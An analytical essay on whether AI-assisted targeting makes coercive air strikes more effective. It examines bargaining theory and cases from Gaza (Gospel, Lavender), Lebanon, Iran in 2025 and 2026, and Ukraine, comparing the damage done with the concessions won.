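In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* (2024), Post and Sechser find from data on crisis threats that mobilizing forces makes compellent threats more effective, probably because it shifts the local balance of military power. They find little evidence that targets give in because backing down would hurt the threatener politically.

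Their finding suggests that AI could make air threats more effective through its effect on p. If software lets the same aircraft destroy more of an army, sending those aircraft would change the local balance more than it did in any of Post's cases, which would weaken her fourth reason. But the opponent would have to know this and depend on forces that aircraft can find.

Experiments give only limited support to the idea that costly signals are more credible. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, randomly assigned some participants high resolve and let them spend resources to show it. Those with high resolve were more likely to spend, but the recipients of these signals did not yield as the spenders expected. In the experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, most kinds of low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones, and credibility rose sharply only when the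 cost was high.

If governments react the same way, air strikes may already have been too cheap to signal resolve, in which case making them cheaper would not weaken the attacker's bargaining position. But experiment participants face far smaller stakes than governments do. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* (Glick-Unterman, 2020), a Stanford honours thesis based on more than 124,000 archival documents, found that in real crises since 1970, beyond some point, costlier American signals went with fewer concessions. The most expensive moves may come late, when compellence is already failing and the United States is preparing for war.

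### The case for cheap threats

The political scientist Amy Zegart reverses the signalling argument in *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014). In her view, costly signals show that a state is willing to start fighting but not that it can keep going. Ground troops impress an opponent at first, but the opponent knows that voters will tire of casualties. A state with armed drones can keep attacking for years without risking a pilot, and this low cost makes its threat believable.

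Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign officers studying at American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. *Cheap fights, credible threats* reports that the officers found costly signals less credible than theorists assume. According to Stanford's account of the research, she has in mind future drones that resemble unmanned fighter jets, used against opponents that have none. Experienced officers are a better sample than students in a laboratory, but their survey answers are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do under attack. The record of drone strikes doesn't help much, because the United States has used drones to kill particular people, which is brute force rather than coercion (Pfundstein 2013, *Compellent Military Threats in U.S. Foreign Policy*).

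Both sides of this argument can be right, depending on the opponent. Suppose a half-hearted attacker will bear a total cost of 0.05 and a determined one 0.2. If each month of bombing costs 0.05, the half-hearted attacker can continue for one month and the determined one for four. If a month costs 0.01, they can continue for five months and twenty. A target that can hold out for three months would need to know which attacker it faced when a month costs 0.05, because it could outlast only the half-hearted one. When a month costs 0.01, either attacker can outlast the target, so it should concede without needing to know.

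A target that can survive bombing indefinitely has no reason to concede just because the attacker can keep bombing. Its decision depends only on whether it expects the attacker to eventually send an army, and cheap bombing is no evidence of that. Cheap, sustained strikes should therefore work better against opponents that bombing can wear down than against those that only ground forces can beat.

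Zegart's argument also applies only partly to AI targeting. A drone keeps a pilot out of danger for as long as the flights continue. Targeting software saves analysts' time but not weapons, so a force that strikes faster uses up its stocks sooner. An opponent that knows the size of those stocks can estimate how long it has to wait.

### The promise to stop

The analysis so far has assumed that the dispute ends if B gives in, but in a real dispute A can come back with another demand. Fearon treats this commitment problem as the second main cause of war between rational governments, and Powell (2006) argues that such problems may explain what hidden information cannot.

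In the first example, A demands 0.70 and B's cost of war, k, lies somewhere between 0 and 0.4. Suppose B expects A to return later and take another 0.1 with probability r, while a war would settle the dispute for good. B then expects to lose the original 0.1 plus a further 0.1r by accepting, so it refuses whenever k is less than 0.1 + 0.1r. With A's demand unchanged, the chance of war is 25 percent, as before, if B is sure that A won't return, 37.5 percent if B thinks a return is as likely as not, and 50 percent if B is certain of it.

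Lowering the cost of force raises r. If a new round of strikes costs A 0.2, A would lose by starting one for a gain of 0.1, and B can rely on that without trusting A. If the round costs 0.04, the same gain would make striking again worthwhile, so B loses that assurance.

In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union. Stalin seems to have wanted the islands for the defense of Leningrad, but Fearon writes that one of the main Finnish objections was that he might use them to press for more. Both sides would have preferred to avoid the war that followed. Sechser applies a similar argument to the United States, whose targets may resist to discourage later demands because a state that strong cannot credibly promise not to make them.

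The problem is worst when the attacker demands weapons. A government that hands over its missiles or air defences makes the next attack cheaper and more likely to succeed, so it has to trust the attacker more after conceding than before. If AI makes that attack cheaper still, the government has to rely even more on the attacker's promise. A target that complies with a threat to take territory at a distant border, or to punish one particular act, is better able to defend itself afterwards than one that gives up weapons.

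An attacker can try to make a second attack harder or less attractive for itself. It can withdraw the forces it used, sign an agreement whose breach would anger its allies, or give the target something of value that a new attack would put at risk. The withdrawal of aircraft carriers and tanker planes is easy to observe, but the target list stays in the attacker's database. If Maven can update that list in days, the target's warning time is the time the attacker needs to bring back its aircraft and munitions.

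## What did AI-assisted strikes achieve before 2026?

Between 2023 and 2025, Israel used AI to help choose targets in its wars against Hamas in Gaza, Hezbollah in Lebanon, and Iran. All three wars led to ceasefires that American officials helped arrange. Whether the targeting helped coerce Israel's opponents depends on what Israel demanded, what they conceded, and what other pressures they faced.

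### Gaza: refilling the target bank

In earlier conflicts the Israeli air force ran out of known targets after a few weeks. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes how Israel created a directorate in 2019 to build a "bank" of targets in advance. Its best-known tool is Habsora, or "the Gospel", which searches intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts for signs of tunnels, rocket launchers and buildings that militants use. An analyst checks each suggestion, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the bank. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, image recognition cut a week of this work to 30 minutes.

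A second program, Lavender, is used to find people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024), an investigation that draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the program gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. It learns from the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often raises a person's score. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

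Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel found 100 a day. That 730-fold increase would account for only part of the bombing. Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), and at 100 a day the Gospel would have supplied fewer than 7,000 of them. The Israeli military said the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets by 2 November, but that figure probably includes many sites that analysts had collected over years.

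The bombing was also fastest at the start, while Israel still had its existing list of targets to work through. It struck nearly 540 targets a day in the first five days, about 450 a day over the first four weeks, and about 250 a day in the first half of December. Two people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that AI let the campaign continue without interruption when the target bank ran low. So AI seems to have prolonged the bombing more than it sped it up, as one would expect when a force starts with many prepared targets.

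### Errors, reviews and the military's account

About two weeks into the war, officers checked several hundred of Lavender's names and found that 90 percent belonged to people affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the list for general use. If the 10 percent error rate held across all 37,000 names, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

The true number could be higher, because the error rate depends on the score at which someone becomes a target. An officer told Abraham that his unit attacked people with lower scores on days when targets ran short, and that a broader definition of "operative" sometimes brought in police and civil defence workers. Gaza has 2.3 million people, so 3,700 mistakes means that about one in 600 residents who were not militants was wrongly marked as one. If a lower cutoff had doubled that rate without finding more militants, about 18 percent of the names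 would have been wrong. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use.

The Washington Post's sources said human review took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, while one of Abraham's sources spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. Commanders cut that to one when the war began, and some soldiers attacked with none. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. The target centre's roughly 300 soldiers could have spent an hour on every name in about three weeks, so the shortage of time came from the pace that commanders wanted.

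The Israeli military rejects much of this. Its own account (IDF 2024, updated October 2026) describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to examine, and Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. The military's rules forbid analysts to rely on either alone. An authorised intelligence officer must approve each target, and an operational commander decides on each strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

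These are descriptions of the rules, and the officers were describing how people behaved under pressure, so both could be largely accurate. But they conflict on whether the military used AI to identify militants. The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that it did not use any AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the military's data science centre described ranking people by their likeness to known militants, and said the system had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. The lecture makes the denial hard to believe as worded, but it doesn't show how often soldiers skipped the checks.

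Lavender also made some strikes less precise. Finding junior militants had become easy, but guided bombs were scarce, so the army often used unguided ones on their homes. Officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF denies setting such limits by category. If the officers are right, people chose that limit, but the software put far more junior militants on the list it applied to.

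### What Hamas conceded

In October 2023 Israel's war cabinet set out to end Hamas's rule and dismantle its forces, remove the threat from Gaza, recover about 250 hostages and secure the border. Meeting the first goal would have ended Hamas as an organisation, so Israel pursued it mainly by brute force. Recovering the hostages required Hamas to agree, unless Israeli troops could find them.

Some of the bombing was meant to produce such decisions. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reports that 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets were "power targets", such as residential towers, banks and universities. Intelligence sources said the purpose was the old punishment strategy of shocking civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Israel had destroyed nine towers for the same reason in 2021. A security source who had followed Hamas said "it didn't work", because Hamas's leaders did not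 care about the buildings or the people who lost them.

Hamas did release hostages, in three main deals:

| Deal | Living hostages freed | Palestinian prisoners freed | What else Israel gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 105 | 240 | A week's truce |
| January 2025 | 30 | About 1,800 | A two-month truce and a partial withdrawal |
| October 2025 | 20 | Nearly 2,000 | A ceasefire and a partial withdrawal |

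These deals freed about 155 living hostages, while Israeli troops rescued eight. The number of prisoners Israel released per living hostage rose from two or three in the first deal to about 60 in the second and 100 in the third. The comparison is rough because the first group was mostly women, children and Thai farm workers, Hamas demanded more for soldiers and men of military age, and the later deals also covered the bodies of hostages. Still, if two years of bombing had made Hamas desperate to settle, it should have accepted fewer prisoners per hostage.

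The January 2025 agreement closely followed a proposal from May 2024. In the months between, Israel killed Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, and much of its remaining command. The strikes and ground fighting may have made Hamas more willing to sign, but they changed the terms very little.

The October 2025 deal is better evidence that military pressure worked. Hamas had insisted on a full Israeli withdrawal before it would release the last hostages, but it settled for a partial one. CSIS's *What Comes Next for Israel-Hamas Ceasefire?* points to the ground offensive in Gaza City, which could have killed or freed the hostages and destroyed Hamas's last important source of leverage. By agreeing, Hamas stopped the offensive and kept its standing with the mediators. This was coercion by denial, but the threat came from ground troops closing in on the places where Hamas held the hostages.

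Mediation mattered at least as much. US officials told the Associated Press that Hamas had come to see the hostages as more of a liability than an asset (*At a key moment in talks that led to the Gaza ceasefire*, 2025). A Palestinian official quoted in Global Village Space's *Trusting Trump* said Hamas believed that holding them reduced support for the Palestinians abroad, and that without them Israel would have no credible reason to resume the war. Hamas received no written guarantees, only verbal assurances from the United States, Egypt, Qatar and Turkey. It accepted these partly because it thought President Trump could restrain Israel. "Though theatrical, he does what he says," one official told Reuters, in a report carried by Al-Monitor (2025).

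Hamas had also been ready to trade before the Gaza City offensive peaked. FOX 21's *At a key moment in talks that led to the Gaza ceasefire* reports that weeks earlier Hamas had accepted a proposal that mediators called almost identical to one Israel had approved, and that neither Israel nor the United States publicly responded. On 9 September, Israel tried and failed to kill Hamas's negotiators with an air strike on Doha, the capital of Qatar, an American ally. The strike angered Washington and may have brought the deal closer by leading the United States to put pressure on Israel.

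Hamas still did not give up its weapons after two years in which Israel never lacked targets. Bloomberg Government's *Hamas Agrees to Release Israeli Hostages But Sets Conditions* (2025) notes that Hamas's reply to Trump's plan agreed to free the hostages but did not address disarmament. Hamas had seized the hostages in order to trade them, and it kept the weapons it needed to remain an armed force.

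### Lebanon, autumn 2024

Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese movement, began firing rockets into northern Israel the day after Hamas's attack in October 2023. Some 60,000 Israelis left their homes. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said the fire would stop only when the war in Gaza ended. Israel wanted Hezbollah to stop firing regardless of Gaza and to move its fighters north of the Litani River, as a UN resolution had required since 2006. Israel was demanding much less of Hezbollah than of Hamas, because Hezbollah could comply and survive.

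For eleven months Israel and Hezbollah traded limited strikes without result. On 17 and 18 September 2024, thousands of pagers and walkie-talkies that Israel had rigged with explosives blew up, killing dozens of people and wounding about 3,000. On 23 September Israel said it had struck about 1,600 targets in a day, and Lebanese authorities counted more than 500 dead. Four days later Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in his bunker in Beirut, and on 1 October its troops crossed into Lebanon.

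Hezbollah changed its position quickly. On 8 October its deputy leader, Naim Qassem, endorsed efforts to reach a ceasefire without making an end to the war in Gaza a condition. The ceasefire of 27 November, which the United States and France brokered, required Hezbollah to pull back from the border, Israel to withdraw within 60 days, and the Lebanese army to take over the south. Hezbollah had fired about 250 rockets three days earlier. This fits the definition of coercion well, because Hezbollah could still fight but dropped a demand it had publicly held for a year. The effect lasted at least until the following June, when Hezbollah stayed out of Israel's war with Iran.

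Precise attacks clearly had a lot to do with this. They killed most of Hezbollah's senior commanders, wrecked its communications and destroyed many of its missiles before it could use them. Hezbollah could still negotiate after its leaders were killed, because its ally Nabih Berri, the parliamentary speaker, could bargain for it. Lebanon's foreign minister later said that Nasrallah had agreed to a 21-day truce shortly before Israel killed him. If that is true, the earlier attacks had already persuaded him to accept a pause, and killing him was not necessary to get one.

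There were other pressures too. Israeli ground troops fought through the border villages where Hezbollah kept weapons and launch sites, which is broadly consistent with Pape's hammer-and-anvil theory. Iran, Hezbollah's patron, seemed reluctant to fight a larger war on its behalf. Israel also wanted to stop. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told Israelis that a ceasefire would let the country focus on Iran, rest its forces and replenish its weapons, and isolate Hamas. Finding more targets would not have helped Israel rest its forces or replenish its weapons.

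AI's contribution is the hardest part to establish. The Jerusalem Post reports that the target bank Israel refilled with AI listed Hezbollah members as well as Hamas members, and according to the NZ Herald, the military had invested in cloud computing partly to prepare for a war with Hezbollah. AI probably helped Israel compile the list it used on 23 September. But Israel had been collecting intelligence on Hezbollah since their last war in 2006, and a force with years to prepare can compile a long list by hand. The pager attack depended on Israeli agents setting up companies to sell Hezbollah the devices, and finding Nasrallah depended on long surveillance and informants. Without AI, the most damaging blows would probably still have happened, though the bombing campaign that followed might have been shorter or slower.

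Lebanon shows that precise attacks can help win a real concession when the demand is limited, the attacker has prepared for nearly two decades, and ground troops follow, but it is much weaker evidence about AI's contribution.

### The Twelve-Day War

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders. The preparation for this attack is better documented than for the strikes in Lebanon. An intelligence officer involved in choosing the targets said that AI helped Israeli analysts sift large amounts of data from October 2024 onwards (Euronews, *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack*, 2025). The analysts grouped possible targets into leadership, military, civilian and infrastructure. The officer's task was to list Iranian generals, including where they worked and how they spent their free time. Spies helped to identify nuclear scientists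 and members of the Revolutionary Guard, and agents smuggled small armed drones into Iran to hit air defences from close range.

Nobody has published how many targets the software added, but the military results were substantial. Israel killed Iran's chief of staff and the head of the Revolutionary Guard in the opening attack, and one strike on a bunker killed at least eight Guard members, including the head of the missile programme. Israel says it destroyed more than 200 missile launchers over the twelve days.

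Israel wanted to cripple Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and the United States wanted Iran to agree to stop enriching uranium. On 17 June Trump demanded "unconditional surrender". American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran answered the next day by firing 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving notice. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

Iran agreed to stop shooting if Israel did, but it did not agree to end enrichment, accept limits on its missiles or hand over its enriched uranium. On 25 June its parliament voted to end cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, and inspectors then had less access than before the war. The bombing set the nuclear programme back by brute force, destroying centrifuges and buildings, but Iran made no promise about what it would rebuild.

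Even the ceasefire has several explanations. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concluded that Israel forced Iran to accept it, partly by destroying so many launchers that Iran could fire only small salvos. If so, faster targeting contributed directly through denial. But Israel had its own reasons to stop, because each Iranian salvo used up interceptors and a long war of attrition would have done it more harm than Iran's leaders expected to suffer by waiting. Reports also differ on who sought the ceasefire first. According to some, Tehran asked Gulf states to press Trump for one and offered flexibility in nuclear talks in return. According to others, Trump approached the emir of Qatar.

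Iran's refusal to bargain over its nuclear programme is easier to understand. Israel attacked two days before a planned round of talks between Iran and the United States, and Iranian officials seem to have assumed that Israel wouldn't strike while talks continued. Afterwards Israel's defence minister announced an "enforcement plan" to strike again if Iran rebuilt, and Trump said he was willing to resume bombing. Iran had little reason to think that concessions would protect it. Trump did restrain Israel once, on the first morning of the ceasefire, when he pressed Netanyahu to scale back a retaliatory strike after the jets had taken off. Four months later Hamas gambled that he would restrain Israel again in Gaza. The ceasefire with Iran lasted eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked together in February 2026.

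### Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI has mostly changed the last few hundred metres of a small drone's flight. Jamming tends to cut the link between drone and pilot as the drone approaches its target. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the software steers the drone into it even if the link fails. In 2025 researchers at CSIS estimated that this raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed per hit falls from nearly seven to fewer than one and a half.

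This gain is larger than any measured for Israel's target lists, and it came at the front, where Pape expects air power to work best. But Russia adopted similar guidance, so both armies became better at destroying vehicles and men in the open. Both sides then suffered heavier losses when they attacked, which made it harder for either to convince the other that it would lose.

By the end of 2025, neither Russia's nor Ukraine's long-range strikes had changed the other's main terms for ending the war. Russia bombed Ukraine's power stations every winter from 2022, but Ukraine did not give up territory to stop the attacks. Ukraine repeatedly hit Russian refineries in 2024 and 2025, but Russia kept its demands. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks and, by its own account, destroyed or damaged nearly a third of Russia's strategic bombers. Ukrainian officials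 said that AI could guide the drones when they lost their signal. The next day in Istanbul, Russian negotiators presented terms that still required Ukraine to withdraw from four regions, including areas that Russia had never captured.

The nearest thing to a concession was a US-brokered 30-day halt to strikes on energy sites in March 2025. Each side accused the other of breaking it, and it lapsed in April. Ukraine made a larger shift in December, when President Volodymyr Zelensky offered to drop its bid to join NATO in return for Western security guarantees. He did so under heavy pressure from the United States, while Russian troops were advancing in the east.

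## What did the 2026 air war on Iran achieve?

The American and Israeli war on Iran is the fullest test so far of AI-enabled targeting as a means of coercion. Before the war, the United States assembled its largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American and Israeli aircraft soon flew over Iran almost unopposed, and Maven helped American staffs choose targets from the first day. The United States also wanted several things that only the Iranian government could grant, so we can compare what it asked for with what it got.

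### From February to December

The strikes began on 28 February, while the two governments were negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme. The first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him.

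President Trump had forecast a war of four to five weeks. On 6 March he ruled out any deal short of "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER", and on 11 March he told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left" to target. US forces had struck at most 6,000 targets by then, and later struck about 7,000 more. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command announced the 10,000th target struck on 25 March and called the campaign "on plan or ahead of plan", according to Israel National News. The pace fell from about 430 targets a day in the first two weeks to about 250 a day in the twelve days before the 38-day mark.

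On 25 March, Pakistani officials gave Iran a 15-point American proposal. It offered sanctions relief if Iran ended its nuclear programme, limited its missiles, restricted its support for armed groups and reopened the strait. Iran refused and asked for an end to the attacks, guarantees against new ones, reparations, and recognition of its sovereignty over the strait.

In early April Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges unless it reopened the strait by 8 p.m. Washington time on 7 April. That day both sides accepted a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had mediated, and Iran agreed to let ships through. Israel then bombed Lebanon heavily. Pakistan said the ceasefire covered Lebanon, but Israel and the United States disagreed, and Iran stopped the ships again. Talks in Islamabad failed within days. The United States began a naval blockade of Iran, which Trump kept in place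 when he extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April.

On 17 June the two presidents signed the Islamabad Memorandum, which lifted both blockades and gave negotiators 60 days to agree on a final settlement. The memorandum collapsed on 8 July, after Iran attacked merchant ships in the strait. The United States resumed bombing, and JINSA's *Iran War Update 7.27.26* (2026) counts thirteen consecutive nights of strikes before Trump ordered a halt on 24 July.

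Since then the war has neither ended nor returned to its early intensity. Trump authorised "massive strikes" and then cancelled them on 1 August, and Iran denied that the talks he described were happening (Xinhua, *U.S., Iran at odds over talks as Hormuz standoff persists*, 2026). In late September negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would end its blockade (The Straits Times, *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz*, 2026). Indirect talks continued into November, when Tehran was reported to have offered conditions for reopening the strait (Gulf News, *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war*, 2026). On 7 December ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled. The Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had said the day before, "There is no trust." The blockade remained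 in force, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and Iran still claimed control of the strait.

### What the bombs destroyed

The strikes badly damaged Iran's conventional forces. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told lawmakers in June that Iran no longer had a navy, only small boats with machine guns that harass ships and sometimes lay mines. He said it could no longer attack with swarms of drones, and that its defence industry had suffered "80 to 90%" attrition and would need years to recover. The Associated Press review that reports these statements, *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (Price, 2026), assesses each American objective. It credits the United States with tactical success against Iran's military but finds other key objectives unfulfilled.

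The damage to Iran's missile stock is the best documented, because American officials made public claims about it that intelligence agencies then contradicted. Iran had about 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war. In April, Ynetnews relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the war had cut this stock by about half. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post account of a confidential assessment that was much less favourable to Washington. *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, gave similar figures. *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026), in Asharq Al-Awsat, cites the Wall Street Journal for the latest estimate, from mid-November.

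| When | Whose estimate | Missiles left | Launchers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | President Trump | 10% | 10% |
| April | US and Israeli officials | About half | Under half undamaged and accessible |
| May | President Trump | 18–19% | No figure |
| May | US intelligence | About 70% | 70–75% |
| November | US intelligence, with low confidence | 1,500–2,500, or 60–100% of the pre-war stock | No figure |

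If the intelligence agencies were right in May, Iran had lost about 750 missiles, a third of the 2,250 that Trump's March figure implies. Iran had probably fired some of the 750.

The April and May estimates for launchers differ partly because of what counts as a loss. The April report combined launchers that were destroyed, damaged or trapped underground in one total, and warned that Iran might repair some and dig out others during the ceasefire. The Irish Times reported that by May only three of the missile sites along the strait remained inaccessible to Iran. A launcher trapped behind a collapsed tunnel entrance is out of use for a few weeks, so an analyst who counts it as destroyed will be wrong by the following month.

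Iran was also building new missiles. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* reported in November that Iran had at least 1,700 left. At 50 a month, it would need 15 months to replace 750 missiles, or about two years to replace half its pre-war stock. That rate is slow, but it is hard to reconcile with the industry having lost 80 to 90 percent of its capacity, unless the losses were mostly in other kinds of weapon.

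### The July target list

The July strikes ended partly because the United States ran short of targets. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), citing two sources, reports that Cooper told the White House the designated targets were mostly exhausted and there was no point in continuing. He also said the two weeks of strikes had significantly degraded Iran's ability to attack ships. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned privately that a shortage of air defence interceptors could leave American forces and allies exposed.

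O'Connor (2026), in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, takes Cooper to have meant the list of targets in Iran as a whole. According to Axios, Cooper was talking only about the area around the strait, and he added that 20 percent of the targets designated for the spring campaign remained unstruck. If the 13,000 targets struck by early April were the other 80 percent, the full list had about 16,250 targets, and about 3,250 were left. At the pace of early April, striking those would have taken about two weeks.

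When the first ceasefire began, American staffs still had thousands of designated targets, so more target processing would not have sped up the campaign. In July the target list for the strait did run low, but software such as Maven cannot add targets that don't exist or that Iran has hidden from every sensor.

### Four demands

The Trump administration's aims changed during the war, so any assessment of whether it met them depends partly on judgement about what counts as a demand. *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) found in June that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. That finding is better supported for Iran's concessions than for the destruction caused by the bombing, so the table separates the two.

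| Demand | What the strikes destroyed | What Iran conceded | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the nuclear programme | None of the 440 kg of enriched uranium, as far as anyone has shown | In June, a renewed pledge not to build weapons and an agreement to dilute its uranium | Talks on the details soon stopped |
| Give up or limit missiles | Up to half the missiles, with estimates varying widely | Nothing | — |
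| Surrender, or a new regime | Khamenei and several senior officials | Nothing | — |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Most of the navy and some of the means of attacking ships | Reopening, in April and again in June | About a day, then three weeks |

**The nuclear programme.** The uranium probably lies beneath three sites that the United States and Israel bombed in 2025. Experts told the Associated Press that seizing it without Iran's permission would be dangerous and require a sizable force of American troops. Aircraft could not seize it by brute force, so the administration needed Iran's agreement. On 29 May Trump said the United States would retrieve the material with Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency and destroy it, but Iran did not say whether it would consent.

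Iran came closest to making concessions in the June memorandum. Iran's pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons conceded little, since it had always denied wanting them. Diluting the uranium would have been a real concession, because Iran would have had to enrich it again before it could make a bomb. But the two governments left most other details for later, and Price finds it unclear whether the talks made any progress before they stopped.

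**Missiles.** The administration announced that it would destroy Iran's missiles and "raze their missile industry to the ground", which is brute force. Only the 15-point proposal turned this into a demand for limits that Iran could accept. Iran rejected it, with good reason, because missiles were its main way of hitting back. The terms officials described in June included no limit on missiles. Press TV's *CIA assessment admits US aggression against Iran has failed* (2026) relays a July report that US intelligence thought strikes unlikely to make Iran abandon its nuclear or missile programmes. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet with an interest in that conclusion, but Iran's behaviour is consistent with it.

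**The regime.** Killing Khamenei was the clearest success of the opening day but brought the least political gain. Iran's system of command did not depend on one man, and his son took over. In *The Illusion of Control*, an article in his newsletter Escalation Trap, Pape argues that such attacks tend to strengthen a government because bombing shifts loyalty from the leader to the nation, weakens moderates and gives the security services more power. The succession fits that argument, although closed states can hide a good deal of dissent. Even if the attack did not strengthen the government, no faction in Tehran had both the wish and the power to surrender. The demand was also of a kind that coercive bombing almost never wins.

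Before the war, the Strait of Hormuz was open, so the United States had no need to demand its reopening. Price describes reopening it as a prime American goal by August, when the United States was in effect bargaining to undo a result of the war. Yet this is the only demand on which Iran clearly gave way, and it did so twice.

The April concession looks the most like successful coercion. Trump's threat had a deadline and named a specific act, as Schelling recommended, and Iran agreed before the deadline passed. Most of Iran's bridges and power plants were still intact, so it could avoid the threatened damage by agreeing. Bridges and power plants can be found without machine learning, so the most effective American threat of the war did not depend on AI targeting.

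But the United States made concessions too. The Financial Times reported that Washington had pushed Pakistan to arrange a temporary ceasefire, and Trump called Iran's ten-point proposal a "workable basis on which to negotiate". Iran agreed to a ceasefire that it believed covered Lebanon, but within hours Israel was bombing Beirut. Whichever side had read the terms correctly, Iran learned that conceding did not stop the attacks it wanted stopped.

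In June, ten weeks after the main bombing campaign had ended, Iran agreed to reopen the strait again. By then the pressure came mostly from the American naval blockade, backed by the threat of renewed bombing. Iran was coping with the blockade better than Washington had hoped. An American official told the Washington Post in May that its economic position was "nowhere near as dire as some have claimed", because it was storing oil on idle tankers and slowing its wells to protect them. Iran got the blockade lifted in return, so each side was giving up a blockade. Traffic through the strait did not fully recover in the three weeks before the deal collapsed, and Price describes the strait as largely closed since the war began.

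### Why two weeks of bombing did not reopen the strait

The July campaign is a better test of coercion than the spring one because the demand was limited, Iran could meet it without endangering the regime, and its forces were already weaker. Yet after thirteen nights of strikes the strait was still closed. Iran paused its attacks when the Americans paused theirs, in what Axios called "quiet for quiet", but it did not give up its claim to control the passage.

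The law professor Michael Schmitt's explanation, in *Strategic Attack on Iran* (Schmitt, 2026), is that Iran's strategy depends less on military strength than on keeping up a credible threat to shipping. Small Wars Journal's summary of the article, also titled *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026), quotes his view that the existence of the threat deters ships as much as its size does.

An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose 60 ships a day normally pass and Iran can hit one ship a week. Each voyage then carries a risk of 1 in 420. Many owners stay away, traffic falls to 5 ships a day, and the risk rises to 1 in 35. If bombing destroys four-fifths of Iran's ability to attack, Iran hits one ship every five weeks and the risk falls to 1 in 175. That is a big military success, but each voyage is still more than twice as dangerous as it was when traffic was normal and Iran was at full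 strength. The risk would be low enough if all the shipowners returned together, but none of them wants to return first.

The example assumes that Iran can find a ship whenever it has a weapon ready. If it can, faster targeting helps only when it brings attacks close to zero, and the last few boats, mines and drones are the hardest to find. Escorts and mine clearance, which the United States and Britain were discussing in July, address the owners' fear more directly.

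### How analysts read the result

Few analysts dispute that the campaign went well militarily but badly politically. They disagree about why, and about whether AI affected the outcome.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The software does not assess whether striking faster leads to strategic success, and Feldstein thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Newsweek's headline goes further than its sources by describing AI as betraying the war, while the former officials in the article say the systems largely did what their designers intended.

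Arquilla (2026), a defence analyst, argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power has failed again even with AI's help. He places more of the blame for the campaign's errors on the US Air Force's obsession with speed. He calculates that 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes for each. That assumes one officer reviewed them all in turn, but many officers work in parallel, so each target may have had much longer. His broader point about speed still holds, because commanders did choose to use the time the software saved on more strikes.

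The public evidence on how far leaders believed that speed would win the war is indirect. Trump quoted percentages of missiles destroyed and Cooper reported numbers of targets, but such figures are easy to count, and commanders in earlier wars reported bomb tonnage for the same reason. New Statesman (2026) says only that leaders may have been persuaded by technologists who promised that AI would at last make air power decisive. Feldstein's account is therefore plausible, though nobody has published a record of the president or his advisers reasoning that speed would win the war.

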